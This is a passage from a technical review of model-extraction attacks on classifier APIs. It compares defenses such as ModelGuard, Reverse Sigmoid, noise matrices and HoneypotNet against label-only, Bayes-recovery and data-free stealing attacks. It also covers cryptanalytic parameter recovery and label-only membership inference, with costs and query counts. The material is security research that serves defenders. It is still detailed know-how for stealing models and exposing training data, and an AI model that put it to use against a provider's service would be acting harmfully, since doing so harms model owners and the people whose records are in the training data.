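The last row uses a figure from *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) for a data-free attack, in which the attacker has no suitable images and generates artificial ones. A multiplier of four could well decide whether this attack is feasible. But even without a defense, the attack is so expensive that, according to Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues in *DisGUIDE*, such methods are infeasible against services that charge per query. For the cheaper attacks,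 even $1,920 is little compared with the cost of building a valuable model. Jagielski and colleagues mention a Google model from the same period that cost $61,000 in hardware for a single training run.

The multiplier is a bigger obstacle when inputs are scarce. Lee and colleagues say that an attacker's most limiting resource is real data, such as medical records or photographs of employees. An attacker who can obtain 4,800 medical scans may be unable to get 19,200. Such an attacker could send unrelated images instead, but would then lose more accuracy by relying on top labels alone. When Orekondy and colleagues copied a classifier of everyday objects using general photographs from another dataset, top labels alone gave 76% to 84% of the accuracy that full probability vectors gave with the same number of queries.

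An attacker with plenty of unlabeled images can use far fewer queries. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, MixMatch, which can learn from such images without querying them, reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 queries, while ordinary training reached 86.5% with 4,000. This sixteenfold reduction would more than cancel a fourfold increase in queries, and Dziedzic and colleagues list MixMatch among the attacks that need only labels. An attacker could also combine MixMatch with clean probabilities, so the defense might still multiply the number of queries, but four times 250 queries would cost at most $10.

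A student trained only on labels matches the target model's probabilities less closely. Lee and colleagues suggest that this matters most to an attacker who wants to use the copy to craft inputs that fool the original. The poorer match may make such attacks less effective, but it doesn't prevent them. Lee and colleagues cite the attack by Papernot and colleagues as an example, and that attack succeeded with labels alone.

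A provider can make theft require more computation without changing the model's outputs. Dziedzic and colleagues propose that the server withhold each answer until the caller's computer has solved a puzzle. The computer must find text that, when added to a string from the server and put through a hash function, gives a result that starts with k zeros in binary. This takes about 2^k attempts on average, while the server can check the solution in one step. The server raises k as it estimates that a caller's queries have revealed more about the model. In their tests, this multiplied the computing effort by up to 100 for attackers and by less than two for ordinary users.

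The puzzles rely on the server keeping a running total for each user, and Tang and colleagues note that attackers can get around this kind of monitoring by splitting their queries among several accounts.

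## Eight defenses under one label-only attack: the ModelGuard comparison

Most of the evidence about the Reverse Sigmoid defense comes from one set of images. In 2024, Tang and colleagues ran a much broader test, attacking eight versions of each target model in the same ways, including with labels alone. One version had no defense, and two used the team's own methods, ModelGuard-W and ModelGuard-S.

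### The setup

The target models classify photographs from four datasets. CUB200 covers 200 species of bird, Caltech256 covers 256 kinds of object, and CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain the small photographs also used in the tests of ADS-C. The attacker sends 50,000 natural images from large public collections, using ImageNet for the birds and objects and the smaller Tiny ImageNet for the two CIFAR tasks. The student has the same architecture as the target model and starts from a network already trained on ImageNet.

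Tang and colleagues assume that customers use the probabilities as well as the label. If y is the clean vector and ŷ the returned one, their defenses must keep the top label of every input and limit the total change:

Σ_k |ŷ_k − y_k| ≤ 1.0

The total change cannot exceed 2.0, which would mean moving all of the probability to other classes. A limit of 1.0 lets the provider move half of it.

Four of the other defenses also keep the top label: Reverse Sigmoid, rounding to one decimal place, returning the label alone, and MAD (maximizing angular deviation). MAD, an earlier method by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, is designed to turn the student's training gradient as far as possible from its proper direction. Returning the label alone breaks the limit on total change because it replaces even a very uncertain answer with complete certainty. The last defense, Adaptive Misinformation, changes some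 labels, so the bound does not cover it.

### ModelGuard-W: the most misleading vector allowed

ModelGuard-W is aimed at an attacker who trains on the returned vectors more or less as they are. Ideally it would return the vector that maximizes the cross-entropy between the clean and returned probabilities, but that problem is hard to solve. Tang and colleagues swap the two vectors in the formula, which leaves an easier problem:

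minimize Σ_k ŷ_k log y_k

The logarithm is most negative for the least likely class, so the solution moves probability to that class until it reaches one of the limits. The objective and the limits are all linear in ŷ, so linear programming finds the best ŷ.

For the photograph of the car, with clean probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.09 for garbage truck and 0.01 for carrot, the solution is 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The total change is exactly 1.0. Carrot now ties with car, so the provider must keep car slightly higher to preserve the top label.

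### ModelGuard-S: one answer for many inputs

ModelGuard-S is meant for an attacker who tries to undo the distortion. It gives many different clean vectors the same answer, so that nobody can tell which of them the model produced. For each top label, the provider keeps an ordered list of vectors, called centroids, and handles a new clean vector as follows:

1. If no centroid on the list for its top label is within the distortion limit, add the clean vector to the end of the list.
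2. Return the first centroid on the list that is within the limit.

Suppose the car photograph is the first input labeled "car". The defense stores its vector of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 as the first centroid for that label and returns it unchanged. A second photograph has clean probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40. Its total difference from the first vector is 0.78, so the caller receives the first vector again. A third photograph, with 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, differs from the first by 1.08, so its vector becomes a new centroid.

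The order of the list matters because an attacker can send the same image twice. If the provider returned the nearest centroid instead of the first acceptable one, an answer could change after a new centroid appeared, and the change would show that the clean vector lay near the border between the two. Tang and colleagues tested this weaker rule on the bird classifier. When they repeated all 50,000 queries, 2,443 answers changed, and averaging the old and new answers reduced the mean error in those recovered vectors from 0.205 to 0.142. Because so few answers changed, they expected no significant effect on the student's accuracy. With the ordered list, no answer changes when a query is repeated. But if a provider kept a separate list for each account, an attacker with several accounts could again collect different answers for the same image.

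A bound from information theory supports the design. If an attacker collects N answers with C classes each, then n = N·C is the number of probabilities to recover, and any recovered set ỹ satisfies

E[‖ỹ − y‖²] ≥ (n / 2πe) · exp(2h / n)

where the left side is the expected squared error over all n probabilities, and h is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the clean vectors remain after the attacker has seen the returned ones. Merging many vectors into one answer keeps h high. But the bound limits only how well an attacker can reconstruct probabilities. A label-only attacker doesn't need to reconstruct them.

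### Averaging every vector that fits

Tang and colleagues also built a strong recovery attack. Given a returned vector ŷ, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the clean vectors that could have led to it, weighted by how likely each one is:

ỹ = E[y | ŷ]

Statisticians call this a Bayes estimator. A full calculation would need every possible clean vector, so the attack uses a sample. The attacker generates many plausible clean vectors, applies the defense to each, and stores the pairs in a table. For each answer from the API, the attacker finds the stored pairs whose distorted vector nearly matches it, averages their clean vectors, and trains the student on the average.

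Against ModelGuard-S, this average is roughly the middle of a large cluster, so it reveals little about any one image. Many other distortions map different clean vectors to different answers, so the average is close to the true vector.

The version that Tang and colleagues tested used information that a real attacker would lack. They filled a table of a million pairs by drawing 20 random vectors around each of the 50,000 true clean vectors. Although they spread the samples widely, the table reflects the range of clean vectors that the target model produced, which a real attacker would have to guess. Tang and colleagues do point out that the attacker doesn't know which true vector belongs to which image.

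An older recovery attack, D-DAE, doesn't use this help. The attacker trains 20 small models on public images, applies the defense to their outputs, and trains a neural network on the resulting pairs to turn distorted vectors back into clean ones. A variant called D-DAE+ trains that network on the million-pair table instead.

The other four of the seven attack strategies are simpler. One is the label-only attack. The naive attack trains on the returned vectors as they are. S4L also trains the student to recognize how far an image has been rotated. Smoothing averages the API's answers to three randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image.

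### What was left of the protection

The bird classifier shows the largest differences. The table gives the accuracy of students trained with natural images. "Claimed" is the drop in accuracy under the naive attack, which a paper that tested no adaptive attack would report. "Left" is the drop under the strongest of the seven attacks.

| Defense | Naive | Label-only | Bayes recovery | Strongest | Claimed | Left |
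|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.28% | 49.10% | 71.28% | 71.28% | – | – |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 57.71% | 49.10% | 71.35% | 71.35% | 13.57 | 0 |
| MAD | 49.90% | 49.10% | 71.16% | 71.16% | 21.38 | 0.12 |
| Rounding | 63.27% | 49.10% | 66.33% | 66.33% | 8.01 | 4.95 |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 49.10% | 67.69% | 67.69% | 39.14 | 3.59 |
| ModelGuard-S | 52.97% | 49.10% | 55.56% | 55.56% | 18.31 | 15.72 |
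| Label alone | 49.10% | 49.10% | 33.76% | 53.33% | 22.18 | 17.95 |

The label-only attack scores 49.10% in every row, as the proof predicts, but most of these entries are not separate measurements. In their reproduction instructions, Tang and colleagues explain that they ran the attack separately only on Reverse Sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation, and that for the other defenses the result must equal that of returning the label alone. Reverse Sigmoid can change labels when it distorts more strongly, so its matching 49.10% does test the prediction. The entry for rounding is less certain because rounding can create ties for the top class, and with 200 classes an uncertain vector might even round to all zeros.

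If 49.10% is the label-only floor, the protection ceiling is 71.28 − 49.10 = 22.18 points. ModelGuard-W's 39 points of protection exceed that ceiling, so at least 17 of them disappear when the attacker switches to labels. Bayes recovery removes most of the rest and leaves 3.59 points.

MAD's claimed protection of 21.38 points is just below the ceiling and would pass a label-only check, but almost all of it disappears when the attacker uses Bayes recovery. A label-only check can show that a claim is too high, but a defense that passes may still provide no protection.

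A thief without the true vectors could still use D-DAE, which brought students to 61.41% against Reverse Sigmoid and 60.94% against MAD. Either defense would therefore leave about ten points of protection against such a thief. Against ModelGuard-W, D-DAE students reached only 23.11%, so a thief without the better table would do best to use labels. These results put the protection from ModelGuard-W between 3.59 points and the ceiling, depending on how well the attacker can guess the range of clean vectors.

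### A higher floor and lower ceilings

Smoothing was the strongest attack on the version that returned only labels, reaching 53.33%. It also uses only labels, so the true floor was higher than 49.10%. If the classifier labels two altered copies of a photograph "sparrow" and a third "finch", averaging the labels gives the attacker a rough probability vector of 2/3 sparrow and 1/3 finch, even though the API returns no probabilities. The student trained on this vector learns that the bird resembles both.

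The improvement requires about 150,000 queries instead of 50,000, because the attacker submits three copies of each image. Strictly, the two sides of the ceiling below therefore have different query budgets. But Tang and colleagues give their attacker an unlimited query budget in principle, and the extra queries need no new images.

| Task | Best student, no defense | Labels, one answer per image | Labels, averaged over three copies | Protection ceiling |
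|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 71.28% | 49.10% | 53.33% | 17.95 |
| Caltech256 | 83.00% | 72.47% | 75.81% | 7.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 55.54% | 61.19% | 4.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.86% | 83.51% | 86.16% | 1.70 |

On CIFAR-100, averaging cut the ceiling by more than half, from 10.4 points to 4.8. A better way of training on labels would lower it further. The ceilings are similar or somewhat higher when measured by agreement instead of accuracy, at 22 points for the birds and 1.6 for CIFAR-10.

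The averaged labels also show that the paper is wrong to conclude that ModelGuard-S is the best defense of all for CIFAR-10, because a label-preserving defense cannot beat returning the label alone. The strongest attack that Tang and colleagues report against ModelGuard-S reached 75.17% on Caltech256, 59.74% on CIFAR-100 and 85.36% on CIFAR-10, all lower than the figures for returning labels alone. In the smoothing attack on ModelGuard-S, they averaged the distorted vectors. An attacker who reduced each vector to its top label before averaging would have the same training data as against the label-only API, and would get the same 75.81%, 61.19% and 86.16%.

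The ceiling is ten times higher for birds (CUB200) than for CIFAR-10, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the number of classes. With only ten classes, an attacker can easily copy the model from labels, and they accept that no defense that preserves the top label can then do much. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Caltech256 has more classes than CUB200 and a ceiling less than half as high. The attacker's images probably matter too. Many ImageNet photographs show the kinds of object found in Caltech256, so the labels a Caltech256 classifier gives them tend to be meaningful. Most do not show birds. If the bird classifier is given a photograph of a teapot, its label is close to arbitrary, but the full vector still records how the teapot compares with 200 species.

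Tang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only 1,000 real images and made the other queries by altering them. On Caltech256, this attacker's student reached 63.16% accuracy with clean probabilities and at most 32.02% when the API returned only labels. A defense that preserves the top answer can therefore lower this student's accuracy by at most about 31 points, compared with seven for the attacker with more images. But a provider can't count on attackers having so few images, since anyone can download ImageNet.

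### The case for ModelGuard-S

Returning the label alone protects at least as well as ModelGuard-S, but Tang and colleagues argue that ModelGuard-S gives nearly the same protection while still giving customers probabilities. On the bird task, it provides 15.72 of the 17.95 points of protection available. It gives up the other 2.23 points to return a vector that differs from the true one by at most 1.0 in total, whereas a bare label can differ by almost 2.0.

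The ModelGuard paper tests whether such vectors are still useful for spotting unfamiliar images, such as a photograph of a texture sent to the bird classifier. The test treats a low top probability as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. The score is how often a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher top probability than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. A bare label always scores 0.5, the same as guessing. ModelGuard-S scored at least 0.8 with distortion limits up to 0.75. Up to a limit of 1.5, it stayed above 0.7 in most cases, which the paper considers acceptable. It also adds very little delay to each answer, while MAD and ModelGuard-W add a lot.

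This is a better argument than ADS-C's, because it identifies customers who gain something from the distorted vector. But the test uses only the top probability and checks how images rank on average, so individual probabilities can still be badly wrong. In the example above, the second photograph came back with a probability of 0.90 for car when the model's own figure was 0.55. A clinic that refers every scan below 0.80 to a doctor would fail to refer a scan whose probability was distorted in the same way.

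The evidence for ModelGuard-S also depends on the attacks that Tang and colleagues were able to run. They acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to build a complete table of clean vectors, and that a better Bayes attack might recover more.

### Do newer defenses report a label-only attack?

Many papers on defenses that alter probabilities still test only attacks that use those probabilities. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a variant of Reverse Sigmoid that distorts an answer only when the model is confident. They mentioned label-only attacks, which are the most likely to succeed against it, but chose to test three attacks that use probabilities because their defense changes probabilities.

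In *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024) multiply each clean probability vector by a fixed noise transition matrix. Each row sets how one class's probability is spread over all the classes. They choose the matrix by simulating a theft and adjusting the numbers so that the simulated student does badly while the service keeps most of its accuracy.

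Wu and colleagues describe the method as preserving the predicted label, and they keep the largest number in each row for the row's own class. That isn't enough to preserve every label. Take this invented matrix:

| From / to | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Garbage truck | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Carrot | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The clean vector 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 becomes about 0.48, 0.13 and 0.39, so car still comes first. But an uncertain vector of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 becomes 0.355, 0.255 and 0.39, which changes the top label from car to carrot. Because such changes can lower the service's own accuracy, Wu and colleagues report their results at a loss of one, two or five points of accuracy.

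When the defense lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by one point, the accuracy of a student that copied the classifier using CIFAR-100 images fell from 85.17% to 61.79%. The main experiments include no label-only attack, so we can't tell how much of that 23-point drop depends on the attacker trusting the probabilities. We can't infer it from the one-point loss either, because that was measured on ordinary test images, and the defense may change far more labels on the attacker's images, about which the classifier is less certain. In the paper's supplement, Wu and colleagues add DFMS, an attack from research on label-only stealing. The student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.56% to 65.18% when the defense lowered the classifier's accuracy by two points, but they don't state whether the attack used labels or probabilities.

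They also report no attempt to undo the matrix. An attacker who learned an invertible matrix, like the one above, could restore the clean vector exactly by multiplying each answer by the inverse.

The distortion in *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is even easier to reverse. The defense adds the same constant to every probability and rescales the vector to sum to 1, which keeps the classes in order. With a constant of 1, the car photograph's vector becomes about 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25. An attacker can subtract the smallest value from each and rescale, which gives 0.92, 0.08 and 0, close to the original. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, students scored only 11% to 15%, but the attackers all received probabilities. The defense distorts only the answers to queries that a detector classifies as artificial, and it cuts off a user when more than half of the first 50,000 queries look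 artificial. The attackers had planned on 20 million queries, so the cutoff may explain much of the low scores.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviews the field from the attacker's side and concludes that no current defense that acts before a theft can stop label-only attacks on image classifiers.

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception to the pattern because it does test a label-only attack. Its defense is meant to give the student a backdoor rather than make it inaccurate. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes the student give a chosen answer whenever a certain small patch appears in an image. The owner could use the patch to prove the theft or to sabotage the copy.

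The defense replaces the last layer of the target model and tunes the new layer in rounds. Each round trains a small stand-in student on the layer's outputs and finds a patch that pushes the student toward the chosen answer. It then adjusts the layer to respond to the patch the same way while keeping its normal answers on ordinary images.

Wang and colleagues ran five attacks with 30,000 queries each. One of them, BlackBox Dissector, uses only labels:

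| Task | Student accuracy, no defense | Student accuracy, HoneypotNet | Patch works, no defense | Patch works, HoneypotNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.64% | 74.97% | 9.47% | 78.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.02% | 38.81% | 0.60% | 80.05% |
| CUB200 | 33.04% | 30.50% | 0.76% | 92.35% |
| Caltech256 | 50.50% | 47.95% | 0.28% | 78.98% |

This defense lowers the copied model's accuracy by only one to three points. The backdoor, however, works at least 78% of the time, even though the attacker ignored the probabilities.

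That would be impossible if HoneypotNet preserved every label. By the proof, a label-only student would then be the same as one trained on the undefended model, and the patch would work no better on it. So the new layer must have changed some of the labels the attacker collected. Wang and colleagues train the layer only to keep the model's normal performance.

In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from information theory. They also plant a backdoor as proof of ownership, and argue that when an attacker takes only labels, correct labels leave no channel capacity for a hidden message. Their defense therefore changes some labels on purpose, more often for images that resemble the trigger. On CIFAR-10, under the same label-only attack that Tang and colleagues used, the student was still 81.60% accurate and the trigger worked 47.8% of the time.

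## How much labels alone give away

The upper limit on protection falls whenever someone finds a better way to learn from labels, as happened on CIFAR-100 when Tang and colleagues averaged the labels. The reliability of a published limit therefore depends on the label-only attack used to estimate it.

A single label reveals little. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes and 6.6 for 100. But this limit is per label, and an attacker can choose the inputs and send millions of them.

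### Stealing without real images

Data-free attacks, which need no real images, can use the partly trained student to design artificial ones. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, begin with random noise and repeat two steps:

1. Send the current images to the API and train the student on the answers.
2. Make new images for the next round. For each one, draw a random probability vector and adjust the pixels of a noise image until the student's output matches it.

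Step 2 requires knowing how each pixel affects the output. The API doesn't reveal this for the target model, but the attacker can calculate it for the student. As the student becomes more like the target, images designed for the student also become better queries for the target.

The choice of images made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.9% accuracy, using its full probability vectors. The student reached 14.5% accuracy with pure noise, 38.6% with images from another public dataset, and 80.8% with the designed images. That last attack took about 750 million queries, which they priced at $187,500. Easier tasks, such as recognizing digits, took about 120 million queries, or $30,000.

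They also tested an API that returns less. The paper's summary figure is an average loss of only 2.86 points of student accuracy, but the individual results vary widely:

| Task | Full vector | Top class with its probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.19% | 88.76% | −4.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.79% | 69.64% | −11.15 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92.03% | 95.43% | +3.40 |
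| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 90.37% | 91.11% | +0.74 |

This was also not quite a label-only attack, because the API still returned the probability of the top class. The attacker divided the remainder equally among the other classes. The closest test to a label-only attack rounded every probability to 0 or 1. The student models for the two handwriting tasks still had over 80% accuracy, a loss of at most about 12 points.

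Two years later, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu trained students using only labels in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*. Their attacker trains a second network, a generator, to produce the images. One part of its training makes the images resemble a collection of stand-in pictures, which can be unrelated photographs or even computer-drawn triangles and circles. Another part rewards the generator for sets of images that the student divides evenly among the classes. This balance matters more when the API returns only labels, because the attacker never sees a class that is never the top answer. Rewarding balance raised the student's accuracy by about six points.

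For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy, the students reached:

| Stand-in pictures | Labels only, 8 million queries | Probabilities, 20 million queries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.5% | 91.2% | 6.7 |
| Photographs from 10 unrelated classes | 85.5% | 90.9% | 5.4 |
| Photographs from 40 unrelated classes | 92.1% | 94.0% | 1.9 |

Some of the gap may come from the 12 million extra queries in the second column. But in a test on a smaller network, the label-only student stopped improving within 8 million queries.

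The ceiling on a defense's benefit can fall quickly as label-only attacks improve. In 2021, a leading label-only method without real images used 4 billion queries to train a student to 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a method that used probabilities reached 88.1%. The two target models differed slightly, but a provider who compared these attacks would have put the ceiling at about 38 percentage points. With the attacks that Sanyal and colleagues published a year later, the ceiling was below seven points.

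Both data-free attacks are several years old and deal only with very small images. They are also expensive. At Amazon's former price of $1,300 per million image recognition queries, 8 million labels would cost about $10,400.

### Recovering parameters from labels

A student model trained on the target model's labels imitates the target, usually with different parameters. An attacker can also use labels to recover the target's own parameters. Cryptographers have led much of the research on parameter recovery, because querying a model to recover its parameters resembles querying an encryption device to recover its secret key.

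In the simplest case, a classifier has two classes and one score, w·x + b, and its label shows whether the score is positive. Repeatedly querying the midpoint between two inputs with different labels, as in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' example, locates the decision boundary, where the score is zero, to about a trillionth of the original distance in 40 queries. The attacker then changes the first feature by s₁, which moves the input off the boundary, and searches for the change s_i in another feature that brings it back. Because the score is zero before and after,

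s₁w₁ + s_i w_i = 0, so w_i / w₁ = −s₁ / s_i

Repeating this for every feature gives all the weights relative to the first, to many decimal places, from answers of one bit each.

Networks with hidden layers are harder to steal from labels alone. Most of this research concerns ReLU networks, in which a neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The score is a linear function of the input as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the decision boundary can bend only where a neuron switches.

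The 2024 attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* uses the flat pieces. Each piece gives a set of weight ratios, as in the simple case, but the attacker doesn't know which neurons were on for that piece and has to try the possible combinations. For n hidden neurons in k layers, the computation grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k), which is about 8 million for four neurons in one layer and about 10³⁴ for ten.

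The largest network in the experiments had 100,489 parameters, but nearly all of them connected its 25,120 inputs to four hidden neurons. All the networks had only two classes. The attacks took between about 160,000 and 107 million queries.

In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, avoided the guessing by using the bends:

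1. Follow the boundary and record the points where it bends.
2. Group the bends caused by the same neuron. They show where that neuron's weighted sum is zero, which gives its weights except for their scale and sign.
3. Find the sign, which determines the side on which the neuron is on.
4. Use the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next one, and repeat.

In theory, the attack's running time no longer grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But comparing a million bends with each other would have taken weeks, so Carlini and colleagues left that step out of the running times they reported. They also read values from inside the target model when they tested the attack on trained networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) questioned the theoretical claim as well in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*

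Two papers from 2026 removed much of the practical difficulty. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster way to group the bends. It sorted 2,000 of them in about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the earlier method.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) found the signs without any new queries. When a neuron is on, its weights help determine the direction the boundary faces, so that direction tends to line up more strongly with the weights on one side of the bend than on the other. Given accurate values for everything else, 50 bends per neuron were enough to find 506 of 510 signs in one trained network. The older method found 337 from the same bends.

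The attack has also spread to other kinds of network. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, applied it to networks that classify linked items, such as papers connected by citations. The results from 2026 include:

| Source | Target model | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, an early image classifier | All convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
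| Li and colleagues | Graph networks with up to 10,660 parameters | Same label on all 8,171 items tested | 49 million |
| Ito and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | All neurons that were on more than 1% of the time | 5 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | All neurons that were on more than 1% of the time | 106 billion |

An earlier attack on the same LeNet-5 layers used the raw scores and took 164 million queries. The label-only attack took about 13 times as many.

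These attacks are still far from working on large models. The six-layer network has about 14,000 parameters. The Llama model that Liu and colleagues used as a target has 70 billion, or 5 million times as many. Adding two layers of 16 neurons raised the number of queries twentyfold. Errors in the early layers accumulate in the later ones, and a neuron that is rarely on affects few of the labels.

The attacker must also know the network's architecture, send inputs with any numerical values, and rely on very precise arithmetic inside the target model. An API that accepts ordinary image files, which have 256 brightness levels for each color in a pixel, would not allow such fine searches. Even with access to the target's internal values, Biswas and colleagues reached only 56% and 58% agreement on two CIFAR-10 networks.

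Someone who only wants a working classifier has little reason to recover parameters. At $1 per 1,000 queries, 106 billion queries would cost $106 million. Lee and colleagues needed only 19,200 labels to train a student model that agreed with their digit classifier 96% of the time. Ito and colleagues report 98.5% to 100% agreement, but they measured it on random noise instead of pictures of digits or clothes.

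Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, as changing the temperature does, changes the probabilities but not the labels. A label-only copy can therefore match the target model's label on every input and still be much more or less confident. So however many labels the API returns, a defense that preserves the top answer can still offer some protection against an attacker who wants the exact probabilities.

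### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which someone who has a record, such as a patient's, tries to learn whether it was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on participants in a clinical trial for one disease, the answer can reveal the patient's diagnosis.

Many of these attacks use the model's confidence, because a model that has partly memorized its training data tends to be more confident about those examples than about new ones. Some defenses therefore hide or distort the probabilities but keep the label, which is called confidence masking. The proof for label-preserving defenses applies here too, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker does with the labels.

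Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) that an attacker can use labels to estimate the missing confidence by altering an example and checking whether its label stays the same. One version of the attack shifts or rotates an image slightly and counts how often the label stays the same. Another searches for the smallest change that flips the label, which measures the example's distance to the decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples, so a label that stays the same under larger changes suggests that the example was in the training set.

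For a two-class logistic regression, distance and confidence are equivalent. An input at distance d from the boundary has a top probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−‖w‖ d))

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Ranking examples by distance therefore gives exactly the same order as ranking them by confidence. In a neural network the match is only approximate, but it was close enough for the label-only attacks to perform about as well as earlier attacks that used confidence scores. They also defeated several defenses based on confidence masking, which had offered almost no protection beyond stopping attackers who relied on the scores.

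The main obstacle was the number of queries. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, put it at about 10,000 per example. They cite attack accuracies on three standard datasets: 89.2% for location records, 87.4% for shopping records and 80.3% for hospital records. Random guessing would be 50% accurate if half of the examples were members.

LoMime reduces the number of queries by stealing the model first. The attacker trains a student on the target's labels, then measures distances on the student without querying the target again. The table shows how often the attack judged membership correctly. I calculated the last column from the target models' accuracy. It gives the expected result of a much simpler rule, which counts an example as a member whenever the model labels it correctly. The calculation assumes that half of the examples are members.

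| Dataset | Smallest query budget | Ten times as many | 100 times as many | Distances measured on the target model | Correct-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location (from 1,000 queries) | 59.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 70% |
| Purchase (from 10,000) | 56.3% | 68.0% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 67% |
| Texas hospitals (from 10,000) | 52.9% | 70.9% | 76.6% | 81.0% | 73% |

In the direct attack, a million queries would cover only 100 examples, or 1% of the 10,000 training examples behind the shopping and hospital models. With LoMime, the same million queries let the attacker test any number of examples. On the location and shopping data, LoMime came within one point of attacking the target model directly, as Oksuz and colleagues say in their summary. Contrary to that summary, the hospital student fell 4.4 points short. It also beat the correct-label rule by only about three points, and that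 rule needs just one query per example if the attacker knows the true label.

All three target models were deliberately trained to memorize their training data. They were nearly 100% accurate on that data but only 54% to 66% accurate on new examples, so a model with a smaller gap between the two accuracies should reveal less.

The defenses that helped in these tests changed the model itself. On the location data, a penalty on large weights during training cut the direct attack's accuracy from 88.7% to 81.7% and raised the model's accuracy on new examples from 60.8% to 66.6%. Differentially private training, which adds noise during training, cut the attack's accuracy to 73.7% at the strongest setting. Both methods change some of the model's labels, so the bound on label-preserving defenses doesn't apply to them.

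### What decides the gap between labels and probabilities

The number of classes matters because doubling it adds one bit to the most information a label can carry but doubles the length of the probability vector. This fits Tang and colleagues' results, in which the ceiling was far higher for 200 bird species than for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Good queries can make up for much of this disadvantage. With drawn shapes as stand-in pictures, Sanyal and colleagues' label-only students reached 88% of the target model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 55% on CIFAR-100. With real photographs of unrelated objects, they reached 96% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 student trained using photographs was 72.8% accurate, less than three points behind a method that had both the probabilities and access to the target model's internals.

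An attacker who sees only labels can estimate a missing probability from the labels of nearby inputs, but needs several queries to learn what one query would reveal if the API returned probabilities. Returning only labels therefore protects best against attackers who have few queries or poor inputs. A ceiling on protection measured with 50,000 queries may be much too high for an attacker who can make 8 million.

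## Defenses that change some labels

A defense that changes some top labels can push a student's accuracy below the label-only floor, but it may also make the service less accurate. Customers and attackers often send different inputs, so providers hope to avoid this loss. Suppose a defense changes the label on 2% of customers' photographs and 60% of an attacker's. The service loses at most two percentage points of accuracy on customers' photographs, while most of the attacker's labels are false.

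### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs

Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defense, treats an input as unfamiliar when the classifier's top probability for it is low. Classifiers tend to give a higher top probability to inputs like their training data than to other inputs. To widen this difference, Kariyappa and Qureshi also train the target model to give every class equal probability on unrelated images.

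A second network, the misinformation model, supplies the wrong answers. It learns to give as little probability as possible to the correct class. If f(x) is the target model's vector and g(x) is the misinformation model's, the API returns

D(x) = (1 − α) f(x) + α g(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 (m − τ)))

where m is the highest probability in f(x) and τ is a threshold. When m is 0.01 above the threshold, α is about 0.00005. When m is 0.01 below it, α is about 0.99995. The defense is in effect a switch between a true answer and a false one.

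Raising τ catches more of the attacker's inputs, but also more of the customers'. The loss of accuracy understates the harm to customers, because the model is often wrong on doubtful inputs anyway. If 2% of customers' inputs fall below the threshold and the model would have labeled half of those correctly, accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the full 2% get an answer that the provider intends to be wrong.

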